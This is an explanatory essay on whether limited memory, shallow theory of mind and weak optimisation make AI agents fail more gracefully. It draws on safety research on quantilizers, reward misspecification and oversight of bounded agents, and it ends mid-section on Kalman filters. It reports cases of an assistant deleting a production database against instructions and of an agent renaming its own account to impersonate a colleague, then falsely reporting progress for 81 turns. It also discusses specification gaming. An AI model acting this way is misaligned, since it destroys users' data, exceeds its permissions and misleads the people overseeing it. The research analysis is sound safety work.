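# Does limited memory and theory of mind make AI agents fail gracefully?

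## What the claim says and how graceful failure is measured

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Every such agent is bounded, meaning that limits on its memory, computation or information keep it from acting as an ideal agent would. It can see only part of its past, and it has only a shallow model of the people and programs around it. Some safety researchers argue that these limits, which developers mostly treat as defects, should make an agent's worst failures milder than those of an agent without them, because a bounded agent pursues a mistaken goal less forcefully, holds fewer grudges and schemes less.

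The idea of a bounded agent is older than language models. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed bounded optimality, the best behaviour any program could produce on a given machine, as a replacement for perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that searches until it finds the right move may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. An agent can be well designed for its limits and still fail badly, because bounded optimality doesn't rule out a rare and very large loss.

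### Memory in a language-model agent

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the surrounding software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness and the model work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are numbers that represent short pieces of text. It then produces either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries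 the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

So a Codex session retains only the parts of its past that the harness puts back into the prompt. The prompt cannot grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the text used in training. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2, or roughly 2,500 pages at its estimate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls and keeps every output can fill even a window that large.

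Before that happens, some content has to be removed. Codex uses compaction. Once the token count passes a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a much shorter list of items. In an early version, the user had to trigger this step, and the replacement was a written summary. The current version compacts automatically and adds an encrypted item intended to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation than a summary would. Anthropic describes two other techniques. Tool-result clearing removes old outputs that the agent could fetch again but keeps a record of the call. External notes are files that the agent writes to storage outside the window and reads back later. A summary may permanently lose a detail, whereas a note stays intact, including any mistakes, but helps only if the agent reads it again.

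### Orders of theory of mind

The other limit is on theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and will do. Its depth, called its order, is the number of nested steps in reasoning about others.

Suppose two roads lead out of a town, a motorway and a back road, and the motorway jammed yesterday. An order 0 driver ignores what other drivers are thinking, reacts to the jam and takes the back road. An order 1 driver assumes everyone else is order 0, expects the back road to fill up and takes the motorway. An order 2 driver assumes everyone else is order 1, expects the motorway to fill up and takes the back road, which is the same choice the order 0 driver made with much less reasoning. An extra step of reasoning helps only when the assumption about the others is right. If the town is in fact full of order 0 drivers, the order 2 driver will sit in traffic with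 them on the back road.

An agent's order of theory of mind matters for safety because deceiving someone requires representing that person's beliefs, which an order 0 agent does not do. It may still say false things, but not as part of a plan to give the listener a false belief.

### The case for bounded agents, and its concessions

The 2026 position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) argues that the field should treat resource limits as a feature to engineer. It proposes building AI systems from many deliberately limited agents, each restricted in what it can observe, infer and do. The system's competence would come from combining these agents, as a firm's comes from combining specialised staff.

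The strongest version of the argument has a cognitive part and a structural part. The cognitive part, from Hyland and colleagues, is that narrow agents can be less likely to scheme or harbour hidden goals because their capabilities are limited, and that boundedly rational choice hedges against a badly specified objective. To deceive an overseer for weeks, for example, an agent needs a model of what the overseer believes and a record of what it has already told the overseer, and an order 0 agent with a short memory has neither. The structural part is that small jobs and monitored channels let engineers trace a failure to the component responsible and repair it without bringing down the rest of the system. Other agents can also catch a mistake or take over the work of an agent that has stopped.

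Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar position from a worry about losing control of a system that people cannot interrupt and whose effects have no known upper limit. Mateusz proposes systems that are strong in the abilities a job requires and weak in those that would make them dangerous, a region the post calls the Goldilocks Zone. One example is a laboratory assistant that can search the literature and design and run drug experiments, but lacks the skills in persuasion and computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. Where operators cannot be sure that a system stays inside the zone, they must be able to stop it, and Mateusz expects a bounded system to be easier to stop. This assumes, as the post acknowledges, that harmful effects will become noticeable before they become unacceptable. That is a claim about how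 failures develop, and bounding an agent does not by itself make it true.

Hyland and colleagues concede that over-specialised agents can be brittle when conditions change, and that an agent with limited foresight may follow disastrously short-sighted policies on long tasks. They also concede that groups of simple agents can behave in ways nobody could predict from the members, and that a misaligned output from one agent can enter the context of others and start a cascade. Finally, they accept that agents checking each other provide this protection only to the extent that they fail independently. If three checkers each miss one error in ten and their misses are independent, one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they all run on the same model and share its blind spots, as many as one in ten could.

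To address the brittleness, Hyland and colleagues suggest agents that can recognise the limits of their own competence, so that the system can route a task elsewhere. This is sensible, but it partly relaxes the bound, since an agent has to understand a fair amount about a problem to see that the problem is beyond it. They weaken the argument most when they concede, in a list of requirements for a future theory, that a limit that is harmless in routine work could be catastrophic in a long task. If that is right, whether a memory limit is safe depends on the task.

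Mateusz's post also leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists, and it excludes fields with large downside risks that people still understand poorly, such as automating AI safety research.

### Less power is not the same as a gentler mind

These arguments mix two claims. The first is that a weak agent can do less damage, which is close to a truism, since a calculator, for example, cannot empty a bank account. The second, and the only one seriously disputed, is that a limited mind fails more gently than a less limited one with the same power and permissions.

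Claims about limited memory are easy to confuse with claims about restricted agents in general because both use the word "bounded". Hyland and colleagues' definition of a bounded agent covers context limits and forgetting as well as restricted tools and permission systems. That is reasonable for their purpose, but we would learn little about the effect of short memories from good results in a system that also had tight permissions.

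A real incident shows the difference between limiting an agent's permissions and limiting its memory or theory of mind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recalls that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete, the database would have survived, however good or bad the assistant's memory was. The claim about limited minds implies that an assistant with the same permission, but less memory or a shallower model of its users, would have done less harm. Nothing in the incident supports this, and an assistant that had forgotten the instruction altogether would hardly have been safer.

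The distinction affects how much memory developers can safely give an agent. If the safety comes from permissions, they can extend its memory as far as they like and restrict what it can access. But if the safety comes from the agent's limited memory and theory of mind, every increase in the context window reduces the safety margin.

"Equal power" is hard to define here because memory is part of what makes an agent powerful. A workable test is to give two agents the same tools and permissions, shorten the memory of one, and compare the reduction in damage when something goes wrong with the drop in ordinary performance. If the agent with the shorter memory completes a tenth fewer tasks and does a tenth less damage, it is merely weaker. The claim holds only if damage falls by clearly more than performance does. This comparison requires measuring capability and reliability separately. Rabanser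 and colleagues insist on this separation because a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable within its range.

### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for such measurements comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes three terms that people mix up in ordinary speech. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

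Wang and colleagues apply these terms to language-model agents, using a run from a simulated software company. The agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renames its own account to "Alex Turner" and sends the question to a different colleague. It then reports for 81 turns that it is still waiting, and the run ends with nothing copied. The fault is the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The errors are the corrupted user record and the false belief that Alex has received the question. The failure is the missing repository and server, and the unauthorised change to the company's records.

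Many errors never become failures, because the system overwrites the faulty part of its state before using it or never uses it at all. A limited memory could help in the same way, by discarding a false belief before the agent acts on it, but it could equally do harm by discarding a true one.

Avižienis and colleagues also grade failures by consequence. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude larger. They place degraded modes between full service and collapse, in which a system still delivers part of its service. These modes range from a small reduction in service to a safe shutdown. An agent that stops halfway and asks for help has failed at its task, but it may have failed gracefully.

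### Measuring gracefulness

A failure is graceful when the loss grows in proportion to the fault, the damage stays local, and the system can recover. Each condition requires its own measurement.

Plotting the loss against the size of the fault shows whether the two are proportional. The invented numbers below give the loss, in arbitrary units, for two agents as a growing share of their instructions disappears from memory.

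| Share of instructions lost | Loss, proportional agent | Loss, agent with a cliff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 20 | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 |

Write $L(s)$ for the loss at fault size $s$. The proportional agent satisfies

$$L(s+\delta) - L(s) \le k\,\delta$$

for a moderate constant $k$ (here 50, with $s$ as a fraction): a slightly larger fault causes a slightly larger loss. At the cliff no constant works, because the loss jumps however small the step $\delta$ is. This is brittle failure.

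Averages can hide the cliff. Suppose that 95% of faults remove a tenth of the instructions and 5% remove half. The proportional agent then loses 6.0 on average and the agent with the cliff about 5.5, so the brittle agent looks slightly better. But its worst-case loss, the largest over all the faults considered, is 100, compared with 25 for the proportional agent. The table also shows that Mateusz's assumption about noticing trouble in time holds for the proportional agent, since an operator who sees losses of 5, 10 and 15 can step in. It fails for the other agent, whose losses stay close to zero until the disaster has happened.

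Rabanser and colleagues measure something related in real agents. They run a set of tasks normally, run it again with injected faults such as tool timeouts, and divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. This score is useful, but it gives only one point on the loss curve, and both curves in the table could pass through that point. They score harm separately, averaging the severity of violations over only the tasks in which the agent broke a rule, so that harmless runs do not hide rare but terrible violations. For the same reason, they keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

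Locality describes how far an error spreads. According to Avižienis and colleagues, when one component fails, its incorrect output reaches the next component as a fault and can cause an error there. The next component may be a later step in the same agent that reads the earlier mistake, or another agent that reads a message containing it. A simple measure of locality is $r$, the average number of further errors that each error directly causes. If $r$ stays constant and below 1, one initial error leads on average to $1/(1-r)$ errors in total, counting the first. That is 2 errors when $r$ is 0.5 and 10 when $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ stays at 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, and the failure is cascading.

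Measures of recovery include how likely the system is to return to correct service and how long the outage lasts. For agents, they must also include any damage that remains afterwards. In the case of the renamed account, Wang and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's own state would leave the account renamed in the company's records.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose two measures made specifically for language-model agents on long tasks. Their graceful degradation score gives partial credit. The evaluators split a task into subtasks, assign each a weight $w_i$ so that the weights sum to 1, and add up the weights of those the agent completed correctly:

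$$\text{GDS} = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{subtask } i \text{ completed correctly}]$$

In one task, the agent repairs a program that queries a database far too often. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that manages only the first two scores 0.60, while a pass-or-fail test would give it zero. Despite its name, the score measures how much work the agent got done, which is only loosely related to how gently it failed. An agent that corrupted the data but did everything else would score 0.80, while one that found the cause, left the data alone and stopped to ask for help would score at most 0.45.

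Their meltdown onset point is meant to locate the moment at which an agent stops making coherent progress. It looks at the last five tool calls and computes the entropy of the mix,

$$H(t) = -\sum_i p_t(i)\,\log p_t(i)$$

where $p_t(i)$ is the share of those calls that went to tool $i$. Five calls to one tool give an entropy of 0, and five calls to five different tools give about 1.61 with natural logarithms. The onset point is the first step at which the entropy exceeds a set threshold *and* has risen by more than a set amount since one window earlier. The requirement of a sudden rise is there to separate meltdown from ordinary exploration, in which an agent may use many tools for a long time. But the measure catches only disorderly collapse. Khanal and colleagues count looping over the same tool calls among the signs of meltdown, and an agent stuck on a single call has an entropy of zero,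 so it would never set off the detector.

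## Weak optimisation as protection against a wrong goal

Designers rarely specify everything they want. Suppose a firm rewards a purchasing assistant for saving money but not for quality. An assistant that searches every supplier for the largest saving will probably find a seller whose goods never arrive, because the offers whose value the reward function most overstates tend to rank highest. An assistant that searches less and mostly orders from suppliers people already use saves less money but makes fewer of these errors.

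In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) proved that an agent that weighs reward against the effort of deliberating behaves as if an adversary were about to tamper with its reward. This result is the basis for Hyland and colleagues' remark that boundedly rational choice hedges against a bad objective, and it is the strongest formal argument for that claim.

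### The price of leaving the default

Their agent starts from a default policy, which gives the probability $\pi_0(a)$ that it would take each action $a$ without any deliberation. Deliberating moves it to a new policy $\pi(a)$, and the further it moves, the more it pays. If $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

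The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the agent keeps to its default. The number $\beta$ sets the price: at a small $\beta$ the agent can barely afford to leave the default, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}$$

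and the objective then equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$.

Suppose the purchasing assistant uses its regular supplier 90% of the time by default and a new one 10% of the time. The regular supplier saves nothing and the new one saves 1 unit, giving rewards of 0 and 1. With $\beta = 2$, the two weights are $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$. Dividing by their sum, 1.64, gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The assistant now chooses the new supplier about 45% of the time instead of 10%, but still uses the regular one more often.

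In Ortega and Lee's account, the agent simply tries to maximise reward until it runs out of resources, without calculating this penalty. To an outside observer, the interrupted search looks like a trade-off. A simple search procedure produces exactly this policy. The assistant draws a supplier at random, with probabilities set by habit. If it draws the new one, it orders. If it draws the regular one, it orders with probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, and otherwise draws again. It needs about four and a half draws on average, and its orders split 55 to 45. A larger $\beta$ means more draws before settling, so $\beta$ measures something like effort.

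### The imaginary adversary

Now let the agent commit to a policy $\pi$, and let an adversary who can see it subtract an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward for each action. A negative $\Delta(a)$ raises the reward. Ortega and Lee make the adversary pay an exponential penalty for these changes. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the penalty into a budget and extend the result to sequences of decisions. For a single decision the budget is

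$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le 1$$

Both papers use convex duality to find what the adversary can achieve, but with finitely many actions one inequality is enough. Because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality),

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)}\;\le\;\log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\;\le\;0$$

Expanding the logarithm on the left and rearranging gives

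$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The left side is the expected reward that the adversary takes away, and the right side is the price the agent pays for leaving its default. The two are equal when the adversary chooses

$$\Delta^*(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

So the price of deliberation is exactly the most that the adversary can take, and it follows that

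$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tfrac{1}{\beta}D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\}=\max_\pi\min_\Delta \mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta]$$

where $D$ is the divergence and $\Delta$ ranges over everything within the budget. An agent that can only afford to optimise weakly chooses the policy that a cautious agent would choose if it distrusted its own reward function.

In the supplier example, the worst alteration lowers the value of the new supplier, whose probability the assistant has raised, by about 0.75 and raises the value of the regular one by about 0.25. Both are then worth about 0.25, so the assistant would gain nothing from a different mix. (Ortega and Lee normalise the penalty differently, so both values become about 0.59, but the policy is the same.) The table compares three policies against adversaries with the same budget.

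| Policy | Probability of new supplier | Expected reward as written | Expected reward after the worst alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bounded agent, $\beta=2$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Maximiser | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

The bounded agent earns 55% less than the maximiser when the reward function is right, but the adversary can take only 0.20 from it, compared with 1.15 from the maximiser. Damage therefore falls by more than 80%, a larger drop than in performance, so the bounded agent is gentler and not just weaker.

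Brekelmans and colleagues show the same trade-off in a small grid world where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The agent with the strongest penalty can withstand the largest changes to its rewards, but it achieves a lower value for its objective. With a weak penalty, the agent walks almost straight to the pill and is protected only against a weak adversary.

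### Which mistakes the hedge covers

The guarantee holds only while the error in the reward function stays within the adversary's budget. The adversary can subtract at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a)}$ from the reward for any one action. With $\beta=2$, this limit is 0.05 for the regular supplier and 1.15 for the new one. For an action that the default policy takes once in a million times, it is only 6.9.

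This hedge gives little protection against a disaster. Suppliers in the example could also include a fraudulent website that advertises a saving of 10, when ordering from it actually costs the firm 1,000. If the default policy would use the site once in a million orders, its weight in the formula is $0.000001 \times e^{20}$, or about 485, compared with 1.64 for the other two suppliers together. The bounded assistant would then order from the fraudulent site more than 99% of the time. Its hedge allows for a true saving of about 3 instead of 10, but not for a loss anywhere near 1,000.

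The guarantee also depends on how the agent is bounded. In the optimal policy, the probability of an action falls exponentially with its known loss. If one option on the order form cancels the firm's insurance, and the assistant knows this is worth −1,000, an assistant following the optimal policy effectively never selects it. Another assistant picks the best of three options 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random, perhaps because it misreads the form. It cancels the insurance once in 300 orders on average, an expected loss of more than 3 units per order, which wipes out every saving it could make. Both assistants have bounded rationality in the ordinary sense. Brekelmans and colleagues' lower bound holds for any policy, but for the careless assistant it is far below zero. They also find that the adversary no longer equalises the actions when the policy is suboptimal.

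Forgetting looks more like the careless assistant's problem than like a low $\beta$. An assistant that forgets an instruction to avoid a certain supplier is working from a changed reward, and it may pursue that reward with all the computation it has. The theorem doesn't show that a short memory is equivalent to weak optimisation. Linking the two would require evidence that agents fall back on a safe default when their memory runs out, and the theorem takes the default policy as given.

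### Quantilizers

A different rule for weak optimisation handles the fraudulent website much better. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a compromise between imitating a human and maximising utility. The agent ranks the actions in its default policy by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a share $q$ of the total probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their default probabilities. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the best 10% of what it might ordinarily have done.

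No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the default. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is a cost that the designer failed to include, the bound takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's policy. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ uses the fraudulent website at most once in 10,000 orders, however large a saving the site advertises. If using it costs 1,000, the expected cost per order is at most 0.1, against 0.001 for the default policy and nearly 1,000 for the agent with the divergence penalty. The penalty limits the *average* logarithm of how much more likely actions become, so a tempting enough action can outbid it. The quantilizer's cap applies to every action separately, and no reward can buy an exception.

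The rule is also the best available when a designer knows only that the default policy's hidden cost is small on average. An adversary can then place all of that cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the default, so limiting the damage requires a cap on the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$. Under a given cap, an agent earns the most reward by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, adds that agents maximising a weighted mix of reward and imitation tend to settle on one fixed action, which leaves their hidden losses unbounded.

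Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where the hidden term can be a benefit as well as a loss. The guarantee fails if hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, because a small average no longer means that the losses are small. Suppose two equally common actions have hidden values of +1,000 and −1,000. They average zero under the default policy, but a quantilizer that keeps only the second loses 1,000 every time. When both are unlimited, only imitating the default policy carries a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or imitation, not from any level of optimisation in between.

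Carey also ran experiments in three simulated games, giving each agent a flawed reward and recordings of human play. In one game, a version of Hopper, the task was to move a one-legged figure forward, but the reward measured how far the figure leaned. Agents trained to maximise the flawed reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat simple imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only one where the theory gave them a guarantee. Most of the protection in these experiments therefore came from staying close to human behaviour.

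Taylor herself found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that an agent that quantilizes each decision separately multiplies the permitted ratio at every step, so after $n$ decisions a harmful sequence of actions can be up to $(1/q)^n$ times as likely as under the default policy. Even with a very mild $q=0.5$, this factor passes one million after 20 decisions, and a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at $1/q$, but the agent then needs a default policy over whole plans and must choose a plan before it starts.

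### Heavy-tailed errors

The fraudulent website was one invented action with a finite reward. The problem is worse if there is always a rarer action that the reward function overrates even more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers learn a reward function from human judgements, then train the model to score highly on it, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. This objective has the same form as Ortega and Lee's, with the original model as the default policy.

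Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. What matters is how quickly large errors become rare under the default policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0$$

Light-tailed distributions, such as the normal distribution, don't meet this condition.

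The inequality behind the imaginary adversary shows why the tail decides the outcome. Treating the error $X$ as the adversary's alteration gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

If the tails are light and $\beta$ is small enough, the last term is a finite constant, so a high score on the penalised objective implies high true utility. If the tails are heavy, the last term is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so the guarantee is vacuous however tightly the agent is bounded.

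Kwa and colleagues prove that the danger exists by constructing a policy that exploits it. The policy raises the combined probability of all outcomes with a reward above some high threshold $t$ to $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 to the expected reward. The table gives the resulting divergence for a heavy-tailed reward, which exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and for a light-tailed one, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

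| Threshold $t$ | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in reward requires almost no divergence from the default as the threshold rises. For any target reward, some policy reaches it while staying arbitrarily close to the default. If true utility is light-tailed, this near-zero divergence also means that the policy delivers almost no more true utility than the original model, so reward can grow without bound while the gain in true utility shrinks to zero.

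"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing useful, which is milder than a disaster. But the same theorem applies to harm. If harm under the default policy is heavy-tailed, with rare but enormously bad events, a policy can stay extremely close to the default and still cause arbitrarily large expected harm. A quantilizer's bound on expected harm still holds, provided that the default's average harm is finite, but the quantilizer may achieve little more than the default does. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. Raising the threshold brings expected true utility back to its default level if the error is independent of true utility, has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, and is somewhat more regular than the definition of heavy tails requires.

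Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward functions have such tails by using two open reward models to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked normal, hence light-tailed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Giving the best one they found as 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of divergence for roughly 0.02 of extra reward, so it would be useless as an exploit. Rewards may have different tails when they depend on results in the world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would restore the guarantee against runaway scores, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

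Even when errors in the reward are light-tailed, optimising harder can lower true utility. Suppose a reward function scores very good and very bad actions perfectly but makes large, unbiased, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Most of the highest scores then go to mediocre actions with large positive errors, so selecting harder for a high score pushes average true utility back towards that of a mediocre action. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and utility explains why earlier experiments found that heavy optimisation reduced performance even when the reward looked light-tailed.

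### Imperfect optimisers that can change themselves

These results are all for agents with a fixed decision rule. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines bounded agents that can rewrite their own policy. Earlier work had shown that this ability does not harm a perfectly rational agent, because the agent sees that a successor with different goals would serve its present goals badly and so does not create one.

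Their imperfect optimiser may fall short of the best achievable value by up to $\varepsilon$, where value means the sum of future rewards, each between 0 and 1, with a reward $k$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^k$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the agent's expected loss compared with keeping its original policy can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

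up to a factor of $\gamma$. The reason is that a loss of size $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. An agent that tolerates small mistakes now can therefore choose a successor that makes a huge mistake later, because the discounted cost falls within its tolerance. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could still have earned. A more short-sighted agent deteriorates faster: with $\gamma=0.5$ it can lose everything by step 9.

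Limited knowledge does not have this effect. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect optimiser with slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too much impatience loses a bounded amount that doesn't grow with time. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the worst-case loss is 0.2 at both the first step and the thousandth. The agent keeps choosing well by its own beliefs and goals, and has no reason to create a successor that would choose worse. This difference is a problem for the case for bounded agents, because weak optimisation is the limit that was supposed to provide the protection.

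However, this result depends on strong assumptions. The agent can make any modification at any time, neither its rewards nor its environment respond to the modification itself, it runs indefinitely, and no human corrects it. The result also describes the worst case, so a typical imperfect agent might drift slowly or not at all. The loss matters if developers discount the future only to make planning tractable and still care what the agent does in a year. Measured from the first step, it never exceeds $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't matter to someone who really values the future as little as the agent does.

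Some of these assumptions are more realistic than they may seem. Tětek and colleagues count indirect routes such as influencing the operator or the development of a later system as self-modification, and they argue that a limited ability to self-modify may add up to a nearly unlimited one over time. A language-model agent that edits the notes it will later read as instructions has a modest ability of this kind. But their agent may make any mistake within its tolerance, including the most harmful one, whereas Ortega and Lee's agent makes serious mistakes exponentially less often than minor ones. Tětek and colleagues say that this model in particular would need a separate analysis.

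## Forgetting limits how long an error lasts

Just as weak optimisation protects against a wrong goal, a short memory may protect against a wrong belief, because an agent that discards old information also discards the mistakes in it. Engineers encountered this possibility in the 1960s, when some spacecraft-tracking programs' estimates became less accurate as they processed more data.

### The best memory length for a drifting quantity

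Suppose an agent estimates a quantity by averaging its last $n$ readings. Each reading includes random noise with a variance of 1, and averaging reduces that variance to $1/n$. If the quantity is constant, as the agent assumes, a longer memory is always better.

But suppose the quantity actually rises by 0.1 a step. The newest reading is up to date, the oldest is $0.1(n-1)$ too low, and the average lags behind the truth by half that amount. The mean squared error is the square of the lag plus the remaining noise:

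$$\text{MSE}(n)=\frac{0.01\,(n-1)^2}{4}+\frac{1}{n}$$

| Readings in memory | Error if the quantity is constant | Error if it rises by 0.1 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

With the drift, a memory of six readings gives the smallest error. A memory of fifty readings gives an error about 26 times as large, and any memory longer than 20 readings is worse than relying on the latest reading alone. If the quantity is constant, the six-reading memory has an error of 0.17, compared with 0.02 for the fifty-reading memory. But with the drift its error is 5.8 units smaller, so the shorter memory makes the agent's failures milder and doesn't just make it less capable.

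The best memory length depends on how wrong the agent's model is. If the quantity drifts by $d$ per step and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the best length is close to the solution of $n^2(n-1)=2\sigma^2/d^2$. With a noise variance of 1, this is about 10 readings for a drift of 0.05 and 2 for a drift of 0.5. An agent that believes the quantity is constant has no estimate of $d$, so its designer has to choose the memory length using other evidence.

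The same U-shaped curve appears in more complicated systems. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) tested a search procedure that generates candidates, ranks them with a noisy score and learns from recent rounds. It took 61.2 rounds on average to reach its target when it learned from one round at a time, 41.7 when it learned from the last five, and 195.8 when it learned from all rounds so far. However, an intermediate memory window isn't always best. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) shows that for agents that learn a series of changing tasks, the best window may be infinite, finite or a single step, depending on how the tasks change. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that forgetting helps agents that model their environment from stored experience only when the benefit of removing outdated data outweighs the harm of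 learning from fewer samples.

Forgetting is also a worse remedy than correcting the agent's model. An agent that knew the quantity might drift would fit a straight line to its readings instead of averaging them. With 50 readings, the mean squared error at the end of that line is about 0.08, a third of the lowest error that averaging can achieve. The long memory did harm only because the agent used it with the wrong model.

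### How a Kalman filter diverges

The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the object's state from a model of its motion, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The size of that move, as a fraction of the gap, is the gain. If the model treats the quantity as constant, the noise variance is 1 and the filter starts with no information, the update is

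$$\hat{x}_n=\hat{x}_{n-1}+K_n\,(y_n-\hat{x}_{n-1}),\qquad K_n=P_n=\frac{1}{n}$$

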